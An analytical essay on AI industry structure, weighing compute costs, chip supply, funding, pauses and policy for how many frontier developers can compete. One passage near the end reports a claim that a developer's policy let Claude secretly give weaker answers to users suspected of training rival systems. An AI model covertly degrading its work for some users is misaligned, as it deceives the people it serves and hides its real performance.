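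Most new developers would do better to rent chips than to buy them. With $1 billion a year, a start-up could rent about 49,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour each, or 143,000 at $0.80. Even 143,000 H100s would provide only about 8% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Running models and training them

A glut of chips would help newcomers more with running models than with training them. A single server can answer many users' requests, so a company can run a model on chips scattered among several sites. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast connections. If a bankrupt cloud company had 100,000 chips spread across 20 sites, a developer could use them to serve many users but would struggle to use them all in one training run.

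Mixing chips causes problems even at a single site. Colossus 1 has three kinds of chip, and during training the faster ones often have to wait for the slower ones. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset that xAI got only 11% of the chips' theoretical performance, compared with at least 40% at Google and Meta. The 11% figure comes from that report alone, and xAI did train earlier versions of its Grok model there. Running models needs much less coordination between chips, so the mix matters less to Anthropic, which said it wanted the site mainly to serve more customers.

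Chip failures also matter more in training, because one failure can stop the whole job. Cui and colleagues estimated that a large system would need 5% to 20% more chips than the job requires, to replace those that fail.

Older chips can still be suitable for training. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can offer the best value for some training work, while the largest models run best on the newest servers. A newcomer could train a good model on old chips if it could get enough matching ones in one place. Few sites have that many, and established developers want them too. Anthropic, for example, got the site that xAI had to spare in 2026.

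## Would a slower race leave more frontier developers or fewer?

A slower race would probably leave more frontier developers if it slowed because extra compute had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and fewer if money or chips ran short. A pause could have either effect, depending on which developers it restricts. The leaders' growth rate alone isn't enough to answer the question, because their share also depends on how fast everyone else grows.

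### Relative growth

Suppose, as in Epoch AI's illustration, that two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute.

| | Leaders' annual growth | World's annual growth | Leaders' share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4-fold | 3-fold | 27% | 36% |
| Only the world slows | 4-fold | 2-fold | 40% | 80% |
| Only the leaders slow | 2-fold | 3-fold | 13% | 9% |
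| Both slow to the same rate | 2-fold | 2-fold | 20% | 20% |

The leaders' share stays at 20% only if their growth and the world's slow to the same rate. It doubles in a year if only the world's growth slows, and halves in about 1.7 years if only the leaders' growth slows, provided other buyers take the chips they give up. If both growth rates halved, to twofold a year for the leaders and 1.5-fold for the world, the leaders' share would still rise by a third each year, as it does at the recent pace.

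The case in which only the world's growth slows could not last long. If the world started with 100 units of compute, it would have 400 after two years, and the leaders would hold 320 of them. Everyone else's compute would fall from 120 to 80 in the second year. Other users would have to give up chips they were already running, and would want a high price for those chips.

Still, the recent trend points in that direction. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the world's total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. Leaders whose computing power grows fourfold a year would then double their share in about a year and a half, instead of the almost two and a half years it would take at the stock's recent growth rate.

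A fall in the leaders' share doesn't create new frontier developers either. If the leaders held only 10% of the world's compute, the other 90% might go to advertising systems and thousands of small companies. A new frontier developer appears only when one company gathers enough chips and has a reason to use them for a leading model. Whether that happens depends on why the race slowed.

### If funding collapsed

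Many AI start-ups fell behind even while money was plentiful. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited 14 start-ups, most of them model developers, that had led the field in early 2024. Two years later, nine had stalled, judging by their valuations. Three of the ten best-funded had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or become shells. Newcomers such as xAI, Perplexity and World Labs had overtaken them, but only xAI was trying to build the best general-purpose model.

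A funding collapse would first hit developers without advertising revenue like Google's and Meta's. A start-up that has borrowed against its chips has already promised part of its future income to lenders. S&P Global expects that weak demand could force such companies to sell shares cheaply or merge.

Even OpenAI might struggle, since its finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether it could pay for future compute contracts if revenue didn't grow faster, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). Anthropic looks safer, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used it as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. A moderate shortage of money would therefore probably widen the gap between the strongest start-up and the others.

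Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates how much demand it would take to avoid a crash. On announced plans, computing capacity grows 2.6-fold by 2029, and better software cuts the computation needed for each token by 30% a year. Paid token use must therefore roughly double every year to keep the chips busy. If it grew by only 50% a year, about 45% of the capacity would be in use in 2029. Specialist clouds would then start to breach their loan terms, and some frontier developers would merge.

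Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, expect that a failing frontier developer would be more likely to be acquired than to close, though the new owner might develop models more slowly. Whether an acquisition reduces the number of developers depends on the buyer. xAI's merger with SpaceX gave it access to more capital (Axios, *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning*, 2026) and removed no competitor, because SpaceX had no frontier model. But if one of five equal developers bought another, four would remain and the HHI would rise from 2,000 to 2,800.

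A collapse could also make room for new developers later. Researchers who lost their jobs could start companies and rent cheap computing from the owners of idle chips. But they would need funding from investors who had just lost a lot of money, so the number of developers would probably fall for some years before recovering.

### If chips or power ran short

In a chip shortage, suppliers decide which developers get chips, even though many developers may have plenty of money. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that high energy costs and disrupted supply chains favour large companies that own their infrastructure.

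Matsuoka quantifies the advantage of owning older chips. Running a language model mostly means moving data out of memory, so the study compares chips by the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes). The table applies the study's method to a new Nvidia GB300 and an older H100.

| | GB300 bought in 2026 | H100 already paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost per hour, spread over four years | $2.35 | $0 |
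| Electricity and operations per hour | $0.40 | $0.32 |
| Petabytes moved per hour | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Cost per petabyte | $0.174 | $0.054 |

A newcomer's cost is 3.2 times an established owner's. Matsuoka expects the ratio to narrow to about 1.9 in 2027, then widen to about three if memory prices return to normal in 2028, or to more than four if the shortage lasts until 2030. Established owners continually pay off older chips, while newcomers must always buy at current prices. Matsuoka concludes that the advantage will pass from one established owner to another and never reach newcomers.

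This comparison exaggerates the barrier during a shortage. An owner who uses an H100 gives up the rent it could earn, which was about $2.35 an hour in March 2026, or $0.39 per petabyte at Matsuoka's speeds. A newcomer with a GB300 could charge that much and make a good profit. To keep newcomers out, established owners would have to charge much less than the market price, and they have no reason to while customers want every chip. The cost gap matters more in a glut, when owners of old chips cut prices to keep those chips in use.

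The comparison also applies to companies that buy chips, which model developers can then rent. xAI has leased computing to Google, Anthropic and a start-up, Reflection AI, so newcomers can find capacity even in a tight market. But xAI, Google and Meta also develop models, and each could favour its own laboratory when it is short of chips.

High chip prices may also lead weaker developers to leave the race, if a shortage makes renting out chips more profitable than using them. xAI leased Colossus 1 to a rival instead of using it to serve its own customers, and Meta is setting up a business to sell computing too. Matsuoka already calls both companies "former AI labs", but that is premature, since both still release models.

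A shortage would therefore probably protect developers with long-term reservations and delay new ones. It would also slow the leaders, and a runner-up that kept its chips could narrow the gap. How many runners-up would keep their chips depends on how much the leaders offered for them.

### If extra compute bought less

The most promising slowdown for new entrants is one in which larger training runs bring only small improvements, because developers then have less reason to keep raising their budgets. In the entry formula based on Sutton's theory, a fourfold rise in sales doubles the number of firms if the cost of competing stays the same. With sales doubling every year, a market that supports five frontier developers today could then support ten in two years, although the new developers might need longer to catch up.

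Sales might grow more slowly, because customers have little reason to pay more for models that barely improve. If sales stayed flat, the market would still support only five developers. Ten with nearly identical models might also cut prices so far that some failed.

The cost of competing could keep rising even if training budgets did not. Fideres, a competition consultancy, expects rivalry to shift to what a business builds around a model, such as automated workflows, connections to other software and staff training. A developer might then spend billions on sales teams and free tools to win customers who would find it hard to leave, which would be another endogenous sunk cost. Fideres adds that AI could make leaving easier if models became good at moving a company's workflows between systems.

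The supply of models already looks competitive. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. The number of developers on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stays there for only a few months. But a cheap, fairly weak model can be on this frontier, so the count doesn't mean eight companies could build the best model.

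Customers have not spread out in the same way. In figures that Fideres took from a statistics website, the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85% in May 2025 to 91% a year later. These figures cover consumer use, so sales of models as a whole could still have become less concentrated. But they suggest a company can match the leaders' models and still fail to attract their users.

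### A premium tier above a mass market

The market might split in two, with a few developers selling expensive frontier models and many others selling cheap ones. Matsuoka compares this to luxury and ordinary cars. The premium tier would serve customers who need the best model, such as those doing new science or regulated work, and open models would do routine coding, drafting and search.

Matsuoka bases this on the cost of training. In the study, a frontier run costs $1.5 billion in 2026. The compute used in frontier runs then grows 2.5-fold a year, while the price of computing falls by 25% a year, or by 10% if memory stays scarce. A developer that adapts an existing open model can match the previous generation of frontier models for $40 million, and that cost falls by 40% a year. The table also includes a case that Matsuoka did not consider, in which frontier runs stop growing.

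| | 2026 | 2030, memory prices back to normal | 2030, memory still scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run, compute growing 2.5-fold a year | $1.5 billion | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| Frontier run, compute constant | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| "Good enough" model | $40 million | $5 million | $5 million |

A market that supports five frontier developers today would support about three if premium sales quadrupled and the whole cost of competing rose 12-fold, as the cost of a frontier training run does at normal memory prices. In a lasting memory shortage, it would support two. Below the frontier, almost any company with $5 million could offer a useful model.

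Matsuoka's scenario combines a few frontier developers with very wide use of AI, but it assumes that the race in training doesn't slow. If the race slowed enough that frontier runs stayed the same size, in 2030 they would cost roughly 90 to 190 times as much as a good-enough model, instead of thousands of times as much. A start-up that could raise a few billion dollars could then afford to enter the premium tier, even after paying for research.

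The $5 million is also misleadingly low, because it leaves out the cost of the open model the developer starts from. Matsuoka assumes that someone will keep publishing better open models. If only two or three companies did, hundreds of sellers would depend on them, and the mass market would be less competitive than it looked.

Frontier developers need high prices for their premium models to pay for training, and so far those prices have held up. In late May 2026, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace from 11% of the tokens. But cloud companies now offer software that sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. If that pulled premium prices down, the market might not support even three frontier developers. However, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the bigger worry would be one dominant developer. Investors and customers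 who share that worry have a reason to keep at least a second developer in business.

Matsuoka's probabilities are personal judgements. Matsuoka gives a 25% chance each to a crash in which AI becomes a commodity and to an oligopoly of companies that rent out older chips. Over five rounds of revision, the estimate for a crash rose from 15% to 30% before falling to 25%. Matsuoka also discloses that Claude helped to prepare the study, which concludes that developers that rent their computing, currently Anthropic, are in the strongest position. That conclusion seems too favourable, since Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised its cloud suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity.

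In this scenario, hyperscalers do well whichever tier grows, because both need chips. Matsuoka cites operating margins above 33% for hyperscalers that run open models for customers. That advantage would shrink if businesses bought their own machines to run open models, as some already do to keep their data private.

### If developers paused

Suppose three leading developers are level and three followers are six months behind. If a one-year pause stops only the leaders, the followers can catch up halfway through it, which would put six developers at the frontier. If the pause stops all six, the followers will still be six months behind when it ends, and only three developers will be at the frontier. A rule that caps everyone at a fixed level of capability would also put six developers at the frontier, because the followers could keep going until they reached the leaders.

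In practice, followers would probably need more than six months to catch up, since they would have less to copy. They could then overtake the leaders unless the rule began to apply to them too.

Current pauses are much weaker than this. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks applies only to Anthropic, though the company wants others to do the same (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but that does not commit it to delaying a model. Anthropic competes mainly with other leading developers, so for now its delay is more likely to change the order among the leaders than to let in a new developer.

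Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days could help followers more if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. A leader would then have to wait before using each new generation for research, while a follower could use its newest model at once. The leader could still do research with its older models, though, so the follower would gain less than 60 to 90 days each time.

A long pause would also drive some companies out. An established developer can keep selling its existing models, but a start-up building its first model has nothing to sell and must still pay its researchers and computing bills. A start-up with $2 billion in the bank and costs of $1 billion a year could survive a six-month pause but not a three-year one.

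If only American developers paused for six months to a year, Chinese developers might catch up. That would add developers to the frontier, but the prospect also makes American officials reluctant to require a pause. The leading companies could instead meet privately to agree on how fast to train, but they could also use those meetings to agree on prices.

### Policies that would change the number

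Governments could block mergers between frontier developers, but after a funding collapse one of them might otherwise go bankrupt. They could look for a buyer without a leading model, even if that buyer offered less. They would also need to watch deals that avoid an outright purchase, such as Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff. S&P Global expects more such deals, and the OECD advises governments to examine partnerships as well as acquisitions.

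Interoperability rules, which make one company's products work with another's, could lower the cost of attracting customers. Fideres cites Microsoft's Copilot, which works directly inside Office and Teams, while rival assistants can mostly just read the content there. Italy's competition authority has imposed temporary measures on Meta over claims that it favoured its own assistant in WhatsApp. With equal access to such products, a new developer wouldn't need its own office suite or messaging service.

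Fideres also worries about AI agents that shop for people. The owner of a popular agent might forbid shops from offering lower prices elsewhere. Then a new agent couldn't attract customers with cheaper goods, even if it charged shops a smaller commission. Existing competition law covers such restrictions, but Fideres doubts that authorities will act quickly enough.

Followers also need to be able to learn from the leaders' models. Konwinski reports in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic had a policy that could secretly weaken Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, and that it changed course after criticism. A law that let customers train on the answers they pay for would help smaller developers, but it would also reduce the reward for building the original model.

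Public computing programmes are still small compared with the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than xAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. India's national AI programme has a budget of $1.25 billion, less than Matsuoka's estimate of the cost of a single frontier training run in 2026. Konwinski wants a research centre that universities and companies would share, but accepts that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets.

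These programmes can do more to support the use of AI models than the training of frontier ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run capable open models on its own machines for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A slowdown would also make public computing more useful, because a cluster of a given size would fall behind the leaders more slowly.

Licensing can reduce the number of developers if it costs every company the same. Suppose the tests, security and paperwork for a licence cost $100 million. This adds 2% to the costs of a frontier developer with a sunk cost of $5 billion, and the entry formula implies about 1% fewer firms. It adds 50% for developers of cheaper models with a sunk cost of $200 million, which implies 18% fewer firms. Exempting small developers would avoid most of this reduction, but the rules might then not cover a dangerous model from a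 small developer.

Export controls can suddenly cut off access to an AI supplier. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, the company couldn't tell foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems because the United States could deny them GPS. Governments might likewise pay for AI developers that the market alone would not support, though few countries could afford one at the frontier.

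The United States has also considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies publicly defended open models in July, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the other side in Washington. Banning Chinese models would protect closed developers from some of their cheapest competitors. A ban in December 2026 would have left American businesses with Amazon's Ergo as their best open model, about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.
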